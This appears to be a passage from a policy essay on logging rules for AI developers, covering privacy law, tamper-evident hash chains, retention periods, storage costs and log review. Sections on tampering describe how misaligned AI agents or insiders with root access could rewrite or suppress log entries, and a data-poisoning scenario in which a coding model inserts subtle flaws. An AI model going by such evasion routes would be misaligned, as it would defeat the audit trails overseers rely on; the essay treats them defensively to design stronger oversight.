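The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any developer that offers its models to people in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Under its purpose limitation principle, a company may collect personal data only for stated purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. A developer that logged conversations to investigate misuse could not simply pass them to its advertising team. A logging rule should therefore state the purposes for which logs are collected.

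Data minimisation means that a company may collect only the data it needs for its stated purpose. A developer that kept every conversation would have to explain why metadata or a sample would not be enough. Storage limitation means that a company may keep data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires.

People can also ask a company to erase their data, for example when the company no longer needs it. The company may refuse if it needs the data for legal claims or if EU or member-state law requires it to keep the data. A European logging mandate could therefore override some erasure requests. An American mandate would not be enough by itself, so the developer would have to rely on another ground, such as its legitimate interest in security, and weigh that against the user's interests.

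Logs of full conversations also often reveal someone's health, religion, politics or sex life. The GDPR prohibits processing such data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and a company's legitimate interest is not one of them. Metadata usually reveal less of this information and are easier to defend logging.

The New York court avoided part of this conflict by letting OpenAI drop the European data. That works for a copyright case but would be a poor model for a misuse log, because a user in Ohio could escape logging by making a connection appear to come from Ireland. Keeping a small amount of metadata about everyone would leave a smaller gap in the log.

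### Customers with a promise of no retention

Some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps none of their text. OpenAI calls this Zero Data Retention and says it never logs these customers' inputs or outputs. The preservation order did not affect them because OpenAI had none of their text to preserve. A hospital might want such a contract to avoid creating a second copy of its patients' data, and a law firm might want one for similar reasons.

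A duty to log all text would force developers to break or rewrite these contracts. But exempting the customers entirely would let a criminal with a shell company work unobserved. A better compromise would be to log the account, the time, the model version and the result of an automatic misuse check for every call. The check could run while the model was handling the text, so the text never reached storage.

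Under zero retention, investigators following up on an alert would depend on the customer's own records, which a dishonest customer would not keep. Developers could offer zero retention only to businesses whose identity they had verified, or reserve the right in the contract to save the text when a check detects serious misuse.

Encryption could make full-text logging impossible for ordinary users too. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes plans to encrypt messages on the user's device so that even OpenAI could not read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious cases would reach a small team of human reviewers. This design would be compatible with a duty to log only metadata, but not with a duty to keep readable copies of every conversation.

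### Logging staff is workplace monitoring

Hospital audit logs protect patients, but they also monitor nurses by recording when each one was at a workstation and how quickly they worked. AI logs can reveal much more, because an engineer's sessions with an internal model contain false starts, bad ideas and perhaps a private question about their health.

The GDPR protects employees as well as customers. European regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to monitoring by their employer, so the company generally needs another legal ground. It must also tell staff what it records. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company dismissed an engineer after reading private messages in his work account. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they had not established whether the employer had warned him about the extent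 of the monitoring. In Germany, works councils have a say over technical systems that can monitor staff. American employers have more freedom, though New York requires them to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring.

The Times litigation also led to a dispute over staff logs. OpenAI asked for logs from ChatExplorer, the newspaper's in-house AI tool, and the Times objected that reporters' privilege, which protects confidential sources, covered them. The court refused to order the Times to produce the logs. In its December objection, OpenAI complained that the Times had withheld the same kind of private material that the newspaper was demanding from ChatGPT users.

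Whistleblowers at an AI company have a similar need for confidentiality. If an engineer asked an internal model to help draft a complaint to a regulator about a skipped safety test, the company's log would contain the draft. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, but the engineer would find that less reassuring if the manager named in the complaint could search the log.

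A rule should therefore forbid companies from using the log to identify whistleblowers or rate performance, and managers should not be able to search their teams' sessions. The rule should require companies to log the full text only of sessions that involve one of the three high-risk use events in the earlier schedule. Staff should know before they start such a session that it will be recorded. For everything else, they could use an ordinary assistant with the same privacy that customers get.

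### Letting people see who looked

HIPAA also lets patients ask for an accounting of disclosures, which lists the occasions in the past six years when a hospital gave their information to outsiders, with the date, recipient and purpose. The list leaves out most disclosures, because it excludes those made for treatment, payment and health-care operations. It also omits hospital staff who looked at a patient's chart, so a patient cannot use it to find out whether a neighbour who works there has been reading her chart.

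In 2009 Congress told HHS to include disclosures for treatment, payment and operations in the accounting patients can request, if they were made through an electronic health record. In May 2011 HHS proposed going further by giving patients a right to an "access report" naming everyone who had opened their electronic records in the previous three years, with dates and times. HHS reasoned that hospitals should already have this information, since the Security Rule required them to record activity.

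Hospitals replied that their logs were scattered over many systems and written for security staff, and that one hospital stay could produce thousands of entries. Few patients had ever asked for the existing accounting of disclosures. Staff feared harassment from patients who learned their names. The access report would not have given the reason for each access, so a patient could not have told a snooping neighbour from a billing clerk. The report never took effect. Advisers to HHS recommended a narrower approach in 2013, and in December 2018 the department announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal.

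Some of these objections are weaker for AI. Dozens of people may have good reason to open a patient's chart during one stay, but software does most of the checking of chatbot conversations. A report covering only human readers would be empty for most users. The developer would also have the necessary data in one place if it logged all access to the log, as in the earlier schedule.

Two objections to reports that tell users who viewed their logs remain strong. A report could warn a suspect that an investigation had begun, and reviewers who handle threats have good reason to keep their names from the people who made the threats. The EU's Court of Justice addressed the second objection in 2023, after a former employee of a Finnish bank, who was also a customer, asked who had looked at his account data. The court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches, but not normally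 to the names of employees acting on the bank's instructions.

AI users should have a similar right. On request, a developer would tell them the date each time a person read their logs, the reader's role and the reason, such as "safety alert" or "court order". The developer could delay disclosing an entry during an active investigation, up to a fixed time limit. Employees should be able to request the same information about their own logged sessions. Reviewers would have to enter a reason each time they read a log, which would also help auditors.

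### One event at three levels of detail

Suppose a customer sends a model this message, in which the names are invented: "Dana Whitlock at Corvane Foods has given me permission to test their ordering site. Find a way past the login page. I need it tonight because I start chemotherapy on Monday." The model runs nine commands, and an automatic check raises a cybersecurity alert.

| Detail kept | What the log holds | What an investigator could learn | What would remain unknown |
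|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Account, time, model version, nine tool calls, alert type | Whether this account, or others paying with the same card, had set off similar alerts | What the customer asked for, and whether the alert was a mistake |
| Metadata and redacted text | The same, plus the message with "PERSON" and "COMPANY" in place of the names | That the customer wanted to get past a login page and claimed to have permission | Which site was involved, and whom to ask about the permission |
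| Full content | The same, with the names, plus the commands and the model's answer | Which company to call, what the model tried and whether it worked | Whether Whitlock really gave permission, until someone asks |

The redacted version would be enough for an auditor checking whether the alert system was working. It would be little use to someone trying to warn the company, because it omits the names that would help distinguish a hired tester from a burglar. Yet it still mentions the chemotherapy, which identifies nobody by itself and is irrelevant to the case.

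With only metadata, the developer could suspend the account but would be relying solely on an automatic check. Warning the customer might be fairer after a first alert of moderate seriousness. Metadata would also be enough to detect forty new accounts making the same tool calls in one night, which a person reading single conversations could easily miss.

### Comparing the safeguards

Replacing Whitlock's name with a code instead of the word "PERSON" would allow it to be restored later. Dhiman describes this method for patient data, with the list linking codes to identities kept in a separately controlled store. Reviewers would work with the coded text and look up names only in serious cases. Under the GDPR, such coded data generally remain personal data for a company that can reverse the code.

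Replacing account names with codes does little to protect people whose messages identify them. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* discusses a chat in which someone asked for help with a complaint to the police. The chat contained enough personal detail, reportedly including the names of the user's children, to identify the writer without any account information. Washington Post reporters had found it in a set of 47,000 English-language chats, of which people had read only 500.

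If one team stores the encrypted logs and another holds the keys, a thief who breaks into the storage gets unreadable text. Giving each user a separate key also lets the company make that user's text unreadable, even in old backups, by destroying the key. But separate keys offer little protection against a court, which can order the company to use them.

Requiring a second person's approval to open the full text of logs is meant to stop insiders from reading it out of curiosity or spite. An investigator could, for example, need approval from a privacy officer outside the investigator's chain of command. Waiting for approval would be too slow when someone's life was in danger, so the rule would need an emergency exception with a review the next day. The rule also fails if the second person approves every request.

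PCI DSS requires companies to log all access to their audit logs. When those logs contain conversations, each access entry should include the reason for access and the search terms. Without them, an employee's search for an ex-partner's name looks like routine work. Access entries can expose snooping if someone checks them, but they don't prevent it. The programs that write logs don't need to be able to read them. MedLog's messages go through a write-only connection, so a person who took over one of those programs could not use that connection to browse old records.

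Aggregate analysis lets developers study logs without anyone reading them. In the court filing, OpenAI mentions a study of one million ChatGPT messages in which it removed identifying details and software sorted and counted the messages without any researcher seeing them. Such analysis can show whether requests for help with hacking doubled after a new release, but not who made them. The results still need care, because a count of one user in a small town may identify that user.

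For most questions, a developer should start with aggregate counts and read text, with names replaced by codes, only when the counts are not enough. Restoring the names would be the last step and would require two people. Each step would be recorded in the log.

### Different rules for internal and customer use

Logging rules should differ for internal and customer use. A company is justified in keeping the full text of sessions in which staff work with unreleased or unfiltered models, because these staff are few, the company can warn them in advance, and one of them could do far more damage than a typical customer. By contrast, ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and the great majority are doing nothing that a safety investigator would need to see.

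The rule should require developers to keep metadata for every customer session, but text only after an alert or a reported incident. Developers would need to hold recent text briefly so that it is still available if an alert occurs, much as OpenAI holds API text for up to 30 days. Customers with zero-retention contracts would be exempt from this temporary hold and from the random sample of reasoning traces proposed earlier. Developers should remove other customers' identifying details from the sample before anyone reads it.

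Whether the internal rule applies to someone should depend on what they can access rather than who employs them. An outside tester with access to an unfiltered model should come under the rule, while a developer's receptionist who uses the public chatbot to plan a holiday should have the same privacy as a customer. Customers who try a model before its release fall between these two cases. They could accept full logging as a condition of early access, provided the developer told them before their first session.

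## Storing the logs: tampering, retention and volume

An activity log is of little use if the engineer whose session it records can edit it afterwards, or if the company deletes it before anyone asks for it. PCI DSS has detailed rules on protecting and keeping logs, SOX makes it a crime to destroy records in order to obstruct an investigation, and HIPAA has a general standard on data integrity. None of them requires a company to give outsiders a way to check that it has not rewritten its own log. A rule for AI developers should require this, because an investigator may need to examine the conduct of both the company and its AI agents. Developers should also keep records of changes to a model longer than records of its use. Storage is cheap enough that its cost should rarely limit what they keep.

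### How the three rules protect records

Requirement 10.3 of PCI DSS deals with tampering. According to the text in Microsoft's *Log and Monitor All Access to System Components and Cardholder Data*, only people whose jobs require it may read the logs, and the company must prevent individuals from modifying them. It must promptly copy the logs to a secure, central, internal server or to media that are difficult to alter, so that a thief who takes over a shop's payment computer cannot erase the evidence by wiping that machine. Software must also raise an alert if existing log entries change.

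Under Requirement 10.6, designated servers take the time from recognised outside sources, other systems take it from those servers, and the company must log and review changes to time settings on critical systems. If the scheduler's clock had been an hour slow in the earlier training-pipeline example, the log would have shown the run starting before the engineer approved it, and an investigator might have wrongly concluded that someone had skipped the approval. Agents can take several actions within a second, so their entries should also have sequence numbers.

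Under PCI DSS requirement 10.7, a company must promptly detect, report and fix failures of critical security controls, including the systems that write and review logs. It must document how long each failure lasted and why it happened, and deal with any security problems that arose during it. Without this record, an hour with no log entries could mean that nothing happened or that logging had stopped.

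Section 802 of SOX protects records by creating a criminal offence, now section 1519 of the federal criminal code, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Obstruction of Justice*, a model jury instruction from a federal appeals court, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly altered, destroyed, concealed or falsified a record and intended to obstruct a federal investigation, whether under way or only contemplated. The investigation need not concern finance, so the offence already covers an employee of an AI company who deletes access logs to obstruct a federal inquiry into a stolen model.

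But a company does not commit this offence by failing to create a record, or by deleting logs on a routine schedule with no investigation in mind. Prosecutors can't charge an AI agent, so if one deleted a log unprompted, they would have to show that a person intended the deletion. They also have to prove that the record was destroyed. The Ninth Circuit cites a defendant who meant to delete emails but was acquitted on this charge because prosecutors could not show that he had succeeded. A tamper-evident log, built so that later alteration or deletion can be detected, would make destruction easier to prove.

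The Supreme Court has held that section 1519 does not cover undersized fish, because people do not use them to record or preserve information. A log file is plainly a record, but the status of a saved model checkpoint is less certain, so an AI rule should name checkpoints explicitly. Prosecutions under the section appear to be uncommon. TRAC's *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*, a page from a research organisation that collects federal court data, lists 12 for the 2025 fiscal year, though the count may stop in March.

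HIPAA's integrity standard requires organisations to protect electronic patient data from improper alteration or destruction, but it does not mention logs. A log entry showing which nurse opened which patient's chart probably counts as patient data, but an entry showing that an administrator switched off a security filter would not. An AI rule with similar wording might protect customers' conversations in the log but not the record of changes to safeguards.

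### How a hash chain exposes tampering

A hash chain protects a whole log with the kind of fingerprint proposed earlier for single reasoning traces. Software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's content and the previous entry's fingerprint. The first entry has no predecessor, so the program by Ojewale and colleagues uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of the previous fingerprint.

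The table shows a chain of three entries from the training-pipeline example. The fingerprints are invented and only four characters long. SHA-256, the standard method that Ojewale and colleagues use, produces 64-character fingerprints.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:16, sub-agent a-18 saves change c-553 | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 15:20, engineer u-2210 approves c-553 | 7c1e | b409 |
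| 3 | 16:05, training run r-309 starts | b409 | 2fd6 |

Suppose u-2210 regrets the approval and changes the name in entry 2 to u-3302. An auditor's software goes through the log from the start, recalculating each fingerprint. Entry 1 gives 7c1e, which matches the stored fingerprint. Entry 2 now gives e853 instead of the stored b409, so the software reports a mismatch.

A more careful forger would also replace the stored b409 with e853. Entry 2 would then pass the check, but entry 3 would still list b409 as the previous entry's fingerprint. Deleting entry 2 would cause a similar mismatch, because entry 3 would then follow an entry whose fingerprint is 7c1e. To escape detection, the forger would have to recalculate every fingerprint from the altered entry to the end of the log, which would change the last one from 2fd6 to, say, 91aa.

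Checking one entry in a long chain is slow because the software must also recalculate every entry after it. A Merkle tree is faster. It combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one fingerprint covers the whole log. To check an entry, an auditor needs only one other fingerprint from each level. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports that these take up 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries, which is 14 fingerprints of 32 bytes each. A log of a billion entries would need about 30 fingerprints, or 960 bytes. The auditor could check one session this way without receiving anyone else's. Public logs of website security certificates already use Merkle trees.

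Privacy law may require a developer to delete a user's text. If the developer stores the text separately and puts only its fingerprint in the chain, it can delete the text and keep the fingerprint, which leaves the chain intact. When a year's entries expire, the developer can delete them and keep their last fingerprint as the starting value for the remaining entries.

### What a hash chain cannot show

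An administrator with full control of the log server can rebuild the whole chain, and the result will pass every internal check. Deleting the newest entries is even easier, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log, but this works only if the auditor knows from a separate source what the last fingerprint should be.

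An outside witness can supply that knowledge. Suppose the developer sends its latest fingerprint to the witness every hour, and one hour the witness receives 2fd6. If the developer later produces a log whose fingerprint for that hour is 91aa, the auditor knows that someone has rewritten it, and can use the other hourly fingerprints to find roughly when the two versions diverge. The witness never sees the log entries, so trade secrets and users' privacy are weak objections to this arrangement.

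The witness can confirm only what the log contained when a fingerprint arrived. Someone could alter an entry before the next hourly fingerprint without being detected, so high-risk sessions may justify sending one every minute. A developer could also keep two versions of the log, one for its auditor and one for the regulator. Zhang notes that a full defence against this requires comparing fingerprints outside the system. If the auditor and the regulator both checked their versions with the same witness, at least one would fail the check.

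A hash chain cannot prove that the system recorded every event. If an engineer started a training run on machines with logging switched off, the chain would have no gap. A chain also preserves false entries as securely as true ones, including spoofed tool calls like those in the Hugging Face incident. To find missing entries, an auditor has to compare the log with records from other systems, such as chip schedules and cloud bills. For example, if the scheduler assigned 2,000 chips to a job for three days but the log shows no training run, the developer has to explain the discrepancy.

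### When the developer and its agents control the log

PCI DSS requires an internal log server, which makes sense for a shop worried about thieves. But an AI developer builds its own infrastructure and employs the people who administer it, so it could alter its own logs. It might also have a motive, since it could suffer badly if the logs showed that it had broken its safety commitments. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) includes tamper-proof logging among the defences for systems that train and run frontier models. The attackers it covers include foreign governments, insiders and misaligned AI agents.

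In Zhang's prototype, agents run as ordinary users, while a separate trusted program writes every log entry and refuses actions outside each agent's limits. These protections held in Zhang's own tests, but they do not defend against an attacker with root access (full administrative control of the machine), who could stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the tree. Zhang proposes combining secure hardware with fingerprints stored externally, but leaves this for future work.

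At an AI developer, some agents may have that kind of control. An agent that repairs servers may need administrative rights on them, and engineers may ask a coding agent to edit the logging software. If the edited software failed to write certain entries, no fingerprint would reveal it. A rule could therefore require several kinds of separation:

- The log server would accept new entries from other systems but no commands to edit or delete old ones, and no agent would have an account on it.
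- A team outside research and product development would run the server, and two of its members would have to approve any early deletion.
- Changes to the logging software would need the same independent approval as changes to safety filters.
- An outside witness would receive the latest fingerprint at least every hour.

The witness could be a government agency, a standards body or even a rival developer, which would have little reason to help with a cover-up.

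A rule also has to specify what happens when logging fails. Noori and colleagues say that writing a MedLog record must not delay a model's answer or an alert. That is sensible in intensive care, where a late warning could lead to a death, and it would suit most customer-facing services too. For the three high-risk internal uses, however, a developer should refuse to start a session unless the log server is accepting entries, because an engineer can usually wait.

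### Common errors about retention periods

Of the retention periods associated with the three regimes, only that of PCI DSS clearly applies to activity logs. It is less clear that HIPAA's six-year period and SOX's seven-year period do. PCI DSS Requirement 10.5.1 sets a minimum of 12 months and requires the most recent three months of logs to be immediately available for analysis. The other nine months can be kept in a slower archive.

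HIPAA's six-year retention period comes from *45 C.F.R. § 164.316*, which requires organisations to keep certain documentation for six years from its creation or from the date it was last in effect, whichever is later. This documentation consists of security policies and procedures, and written records of any "action, activity, or assessment" that the Security Rule requires organisations to document. LDM Law's *How Long Must Audit Logs Be Retained* (2023) points out that HHS has never said whether this documentation includes the details in audit logs.

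Schellman, a compliance assessor, explains both readings. HHS's 2017 bulletin on audit controls described audit trails as records of system "activity", which favours keeping logs for six years, but it does not mention a retention period. The narrower reading seems to fit the regulation better, because the audit-controls standard requires mechanisms that record activity and does not require a written document about each act. A report on a log review would fall under the six-year requirement more easily than the raw log would.

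HHS's abandoned plan for patient access reports supports the narrower reading. According to National Law Review's *HHS Issues Proposed Rule Creates New Access Report Obligations*, hospitals would have had to keep copies of the reports for six years but the data needed to produce them for only three. The three-year period would have made little sense if hospitals already had to keep the raw logs for six. Some advisers take a broader view. Linford & Co, an audit firm, quotes the documentation rule and then recommends keeping patient data itself for six years.

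The seven-year retention period linked to SOX comes from a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule for accounting firms. The SEC's *Retention of Records Relevant to Audits and Reviews* (2003) requires these firms to keep workpapers and related records for seven years after an audit or review ends. Section 802 specifies five years, but the SEC chose seven to match the period that another part of SOX sets for audit workpapers.

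The SEC considered requiring audited companies to keep everything their auditors had examined, but decided against it after commenters objected that a company could not tell which of its many documents and databases the auditor had relied on. This rule therefore does not require a company to keep its log of program changes for seven years, even if an auditor sampled it.

The rule requires accounting firms to keep records that contradict their final conclusions on significant matters, as well as those that support them. A developer that decided a model was safe to release should likewise have to keep the test results that suggested otherwise.

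### How long AI logs should last

A fault in an AI model can stay hidden for longer than the developer keeps its logs. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese operatives planting text that enters the training data of a coding model. The model then adds subtle flaws to American software, and its developer discovers this about nine months after release. Logs kept for 12 months would still cover the release but might not go back to when the planted text entered training. If that happened six months before release, the relevant entries would be about 15 months old when the developer looked for them. Under the EU's six-month minimum, the developer could have deleted the release records as well.

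Some faults also develop slowly. Noori and colleagues describe a model at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, that predicted which patients would need hospital care. In March 2023 Clalit switched to a new kit for one blood test, and the results gradually drifted from those in the model's training data. Clalit's monitoring system caught the drift within months. The researchers simulated 18 months without a correction and found that nearly 10% of patients' risk scores would have shifted by more than 0.1 percentage points, and about 1% by more than one point. These errors are small, but anyone tracing their cause at that stage would have needed records from before the switch, which a 12-month log would no longer hold.

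For changes to a model, the retention period should therefore depend on how long the model stays in use. HIPAA's documentation rule is a good template because its retention period can run from the date a policy was last in effect. If a developer wrote a system prompt in 2027 and withdrew it in 2030, the period would begin in 2030.

Developers also build new models from old checkpoints or train them on older models' outputs, so a flaw may outlast the model it began in. The retention periods suggested in the table take this into account, but they are judgements, since there is little evidence yet on how long faults in AI models take to surface.

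| Record | Suggested period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to a model, with approvals and test results | Until the model and those derived from it leave service, plus five years | Harm may appear late, or in a later model |
| High-risk internal sessions that led to a change | The same | The session may explain the change |
| Other high-risk internal sessions | Three years | Insider cases may emerge slowly, but the text is sensitive |
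| Metadata on customers' use | 12 months, with the latest three searchable at once | Long enough to show repeated misuse |
| Customers' text or traces kept after an alert | Until the investigation ends, plus one year | The customer may appeal |

The developer should also delete the two kinds of customer record when the retention period ends, unless a court or an open investigation requires keeping them longer. The words "derived from" could require keeping some entries about model changes almost indefinitely, which is acceptable because such entries are few and contain little personal data. The developer must also be able to use what it keeps. The SEC recognised that accounting firms might have to pay to retain access to older technologies, and an AI developer would likewise need software in 2032 that can run a checkpoint from 2027.

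### The cost of logging a billion calls a day

As an illustration, suppose a developer's models receive one billion calls a day and each call produces 2 KB of metadata. That comes to 2 terabytes (TB) a day, or about 730 TB a year. Keeping an 80 KB reasoning trace for each call would add 80 TB a day, or about 29,000 TB a year. The trace figure is a high estimate, because 80 KB is roughly 20,000 tokens, far more than a simple question needs.

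The table gives the annual cost of always holding the latest 12 months of logs. I assume prices of $20 per terabyte per month for storage that software can search at once, and $1 for an archive that takes hours to restore. These are close to the list prices of large cloud companies in recent years.

| Record | Added per day | Held after a year | All searchable | Three months searchable, nine archived |
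|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata for every call | 2 TB | 0.73 PB | $175,000 | $50,000 |
| A fingerprint of every trace | 0.03 TB | 0.01 PB | $2,800 | $800 |
| A 1% sample of traces | 0.8 TB | 0.29 PB | $70,000 | $20,000 |
| Every trace | 80 TB | 29 PB | $7 million | $2 million |

Keeping all the metadata and traces searchable would cost about $7.2 million a year, or two-thousandths of a cent per call. A developer at California's $500 million revenue threshold would spend about 1.4% of its revenue on this storage, or 0.4% if it archived the older nine months of logs. A company handling a billion calls a day would probably earn much more than $500 million. With $10 billion in revenue, it would spend about 0.2% of its revenue even if storage prices tripled.

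Saved models would add little to the storage needed. A checkpoint with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB, the same as a day's metadata. Making logs searchable costs more than storing them, because commercial log-analysis services often charge for each gigabyte they take in. At an assumed $2 per gigabyte, metadata would cost about $1.5 million a year and traces about $58 million. A developer would probably index the metadata and leave most traces in plain storage until someone needed them.

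Speed is also a solvable engineering problem. A billion calls a day is about 11,600 a second, but Zhang's prototype, designed for personal computers, handled about 400 actions a second. To keep up, a developer could run many chains in parallel and combine their latest fingerprints into one for the witness.

The staff time needed to review logs, the privacy of the people in them, and the cost of litigation are harder limits than storage. Accounting firms raised the litigation concern when the SEC proposed its retention rule. The SEC expected no significant increase in storage costs. One firm estimated that administration would cost $1 million initially and up to $1 million a year afterward. It expected discovery requests and damages to raise its annual audit costs by at least 5%, and perhaps as much as 20%. The SEC called the litigation estimate speculative, and a firm worried about a new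 rule had an incentive to estimate high. But OpenAI's long dispute over 20 million ChatGPT conversations suggests that litigation over stored text can cost far more than storing it.

### MedLog's volumes and tiers

The MedLog pilots measured much smaller volumes. The appointment system in New York produced about 11,900 records a day and the intensive-care system in Bern about 2,000. The developer in the illustration would log more than 80,000 times as many calls as the New York system.

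A developer that estimates the size of its log from the number of customer requests could arrive at a figure that is far too low. In the San Diego pilot, a language model helped fill in quality reports on sepsis care. The median patient generated 63 records, because the software asked the model up to 17 different questions and repeated them to compare the answers. An agent that makes dozens of model calls for each request would similarly generate many records per request.

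The pilots counted the records they logged but didn't measure how much storage they took up. Noori and colleagues estimate that MedLog would need gigabytes to terabytes of storage a day per hospital, compared with kilobytes to gigabytes for ordinary system logs. The Bern team saved space by storing pointers to patient data instead of copies, but a pointer is little help if someone later changes or deletes the original. An AI developer's entry for a training run should therefore include the dataset's fingerprint as well as its location, so that an investigator can tell whether the data have changed.

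Noori and colleagues suggest combining the capture policies described earlier with tiered retention, in which a hospital keeps summaries for a long time and deletes the detailed records sooner.

The paper acknowledges that recording detail only for risky cases biases the log towards problems that staff already recognise. The log would underrepresent ordinary cases, where a slowly developing failure might first appear, but a random sample reduces this problem. At the prices assumed above, keeping even a 10% sample of traces searchable would cost the developer only about $700,000 a year, so the reason to stop at 1% would be to protect customers' privacy.

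## Reviewing the logs

An activity log that nobody reads can help investigators after an incident, but it rarely prevents one. HIPAA and PCI DSS require companies to review their logs, and companies subject to SOX regularly review who has access to their systems. There is some evidence from hospitals that quick review changes staff behavior. AI developers have far more log data to review, most alerts will be false, and other AI models will do much of the reading. A rule should therefore state which logs the developer must review, how often, how quickly it must respond, and what record it must keep of the review.

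### What the three rules require

Section 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D) of HIPAA's Security Rule requires organisations to "regularly review" activity records. According to the compilation by Bricker Graydon, HHS's draft called this duty "internal audit". Several commenters wanted HHS to delete it, and others asked what it covered and how often they would have to do it. HHS replied that it had not intended the term's formal connotations, and that formal audits might be too costly for some organisations. It renamed the duty "information system activity review" and kept it mandatory, but let each organisation decide the extent and frequency of its reviews.

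UW–Madison, a public university, has a policy that shows how an organisation might fill the gap. At a minimum, it requires a closer look after any of four events: a patient's complaint, an employee's complaint, a suspected breach, or a high-risk event such as a celebrity's admission. Three of the four depend on somebody already suspecting a problem. In a 2013 survey of Minnesota health providers, 34% of hospitals and 57% of clinics acted on alerts from their records software, according to the Minnesota Department of Health's *Summary of Proactive Monitoring Procedures*. About 8% of hospitals and 9% of clinics did not check for unauthorised access at all.

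PCI DSS is stricter. Under Requirement 10.4.1, a company must review the following at least once a day:

- all security events
- the logs of systems that store, process or transmit card data
- the logs of other critical systems
- the logs of systems that perform security functions, such as firewalls and log-in servers

Since 31 March 2025, companies have had to use automated tools for these daily reviews. They must use a written risk analysis to decide how often to review logs from all other systems. The PCI Security Standards Council's *To which devices does PCI DSS Requirement 10.4.2 apply?* gives stock-control systems and print servers as examples of these other systems. Companies must also follow up anything unusual that a review finds.

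The PCI Security Standards Council's *Effective Daily Log Monitoring* (2016) compares unread logs to "fortress walls without watchmen". It explains that companies are tempted to skip log review because log volumes keep growing, different systems describe the same event differently, and security teams often put other work first, such as fixing known flaws. Many organisations conclude that active monitoring costs more than it is worth.

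SOX does not mention log review. In practice, companies periodically, often every quarter, send managers a list of the people who can use each financial system and ask them to confirm or remove each person's access. An auditor then checks that the managers replied and that the removals took place. Unlike a log review, this access review does not cover what people did in the system, so it can catch a former clerk whose account still works but not a current clerk who misuses a valid one.

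### Memorial and Target

Memorial Healthcare System, which runs six hospitals in South Florida, had both problems. HHS's *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017) describes how someone used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office every day from April 2011 to April 2012. Nobody at Memorial noticed the access, which affected 80,000 people. In all, Memorial employees and staff at affiliated offices improperly obtained the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of 115,143 people.

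HHS found that Memorial had not regularly reviewed its activity records, although its own risk analyses had identified this weakness several times between 2007 and 2012. Memorial paid $5.5 million and agreed to a corrective plan. It disputed many of the allegations and admitted no liability, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Memorial Healthcare Systems Agrees to $5.5 Million HIPAA Settlement*.

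Software that looked only for unusual behaviour might have missed the former employee's login, because an account used daily for a year looks normal. Comparing the log with a list of current staff would have exposed it. Faegre Drinker's *Costly Failure to Safeguard Protected Health Information from Unauthorized Staff* (2017) says that Memorial first reported improper access by two employees, and later found 12 users at affiliated offices whose access affected another 105,646 people.

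At another hospital, a manager paid an emergency-room employee for patients' information, and the manager's staff used it to sell the patients chiropractic and legal services. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, reports that this went on from late 2009 to mid-2011. The hospital then dismissed the employee for looking up a doctor who had been shot in its parking garage. It did not check what else he had opened, so it did not discover the scheme.

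Target, a large American retailer, had working alarms in 2013 but did not act on them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report that relies on press accounts and outside analyses, gives this sequence:

- **12 November:** attackers entered Target's network, reportedly with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor.
- **About 28 November:** antivirus software detected malicious activity on a server.
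- **30 November:** the attackers installed software to send stolen data out of the network, and a second security product raised urgent alerts.
- **2 December:** the data began to leave, and an updated version of the attackers' software set off more alerts.
- **12 December:** the Justice Department told Target about the breach.

Target's security team did not react to the alerts and had not allowed the second product to delete malicious software automatically. The thieves took details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers. An outside assessor had certified Target as compliant with PCI DSS that September.

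The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff suggest that employees may have dismissed it if the system produced many false alarms. Advisen's *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach* (2014) reports that Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, told the committee the company was asking whether different judgments "may have led to different outcomes". The team had about two days between the alerts of 30 November and the first loss of data. The theft then continued for about two weeks, so a rule requiring a response within a week could have limited it but not prevented the first losses.

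### Evidence that review can work

The best evidence that review changes behaviour comes from a trial at a large academic medical centre. In the first seven months of 2018, its monitoring system detected 444 employees opening the records of patients they were not treating. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) report in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* that 219 of them received an email that night saying that they had opened a record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access is a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. The hospital postponed all discipline until the trial was over.

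| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |
| Repeats involving the same patient as before | 4 | 313 |

The difference is very large for a measure as small as an email, but the trial covered only one hospital, and one of the three researchers worked for Protenus, a company that sells monitoring software. The paper calls the trial nonrandomised, although it describes the choice of recipients as random. Nearly all the repeat violations involved a patient whose record the employee had already opened. This suggests curiosity about particular people more than large-scale theft, so the trial gives little reason to think that an email would stop a spy.

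An AI developer could use the same method for staff. If an engineer opened an unfiltered model for something outside the approved project, the developer could ask why in an automatic message that evening. Warning an AI agent this way would be pointless because a new session normally has no memory of the old one. The developer would have to change the agent's permissions or training instead.

The hospital's system had to identify improper accesses, which is difficult when thousands of staff treat patients together. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) instead describes software that automatically clears accesses that have an ordinary explanation. For example, Alice's appointment with Dr Dave explains why he opened her chart. The software searches the hospital's database for a chain of records linking the patient to the employee. A person needs to review only the accesses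 for which it finds no such chain.

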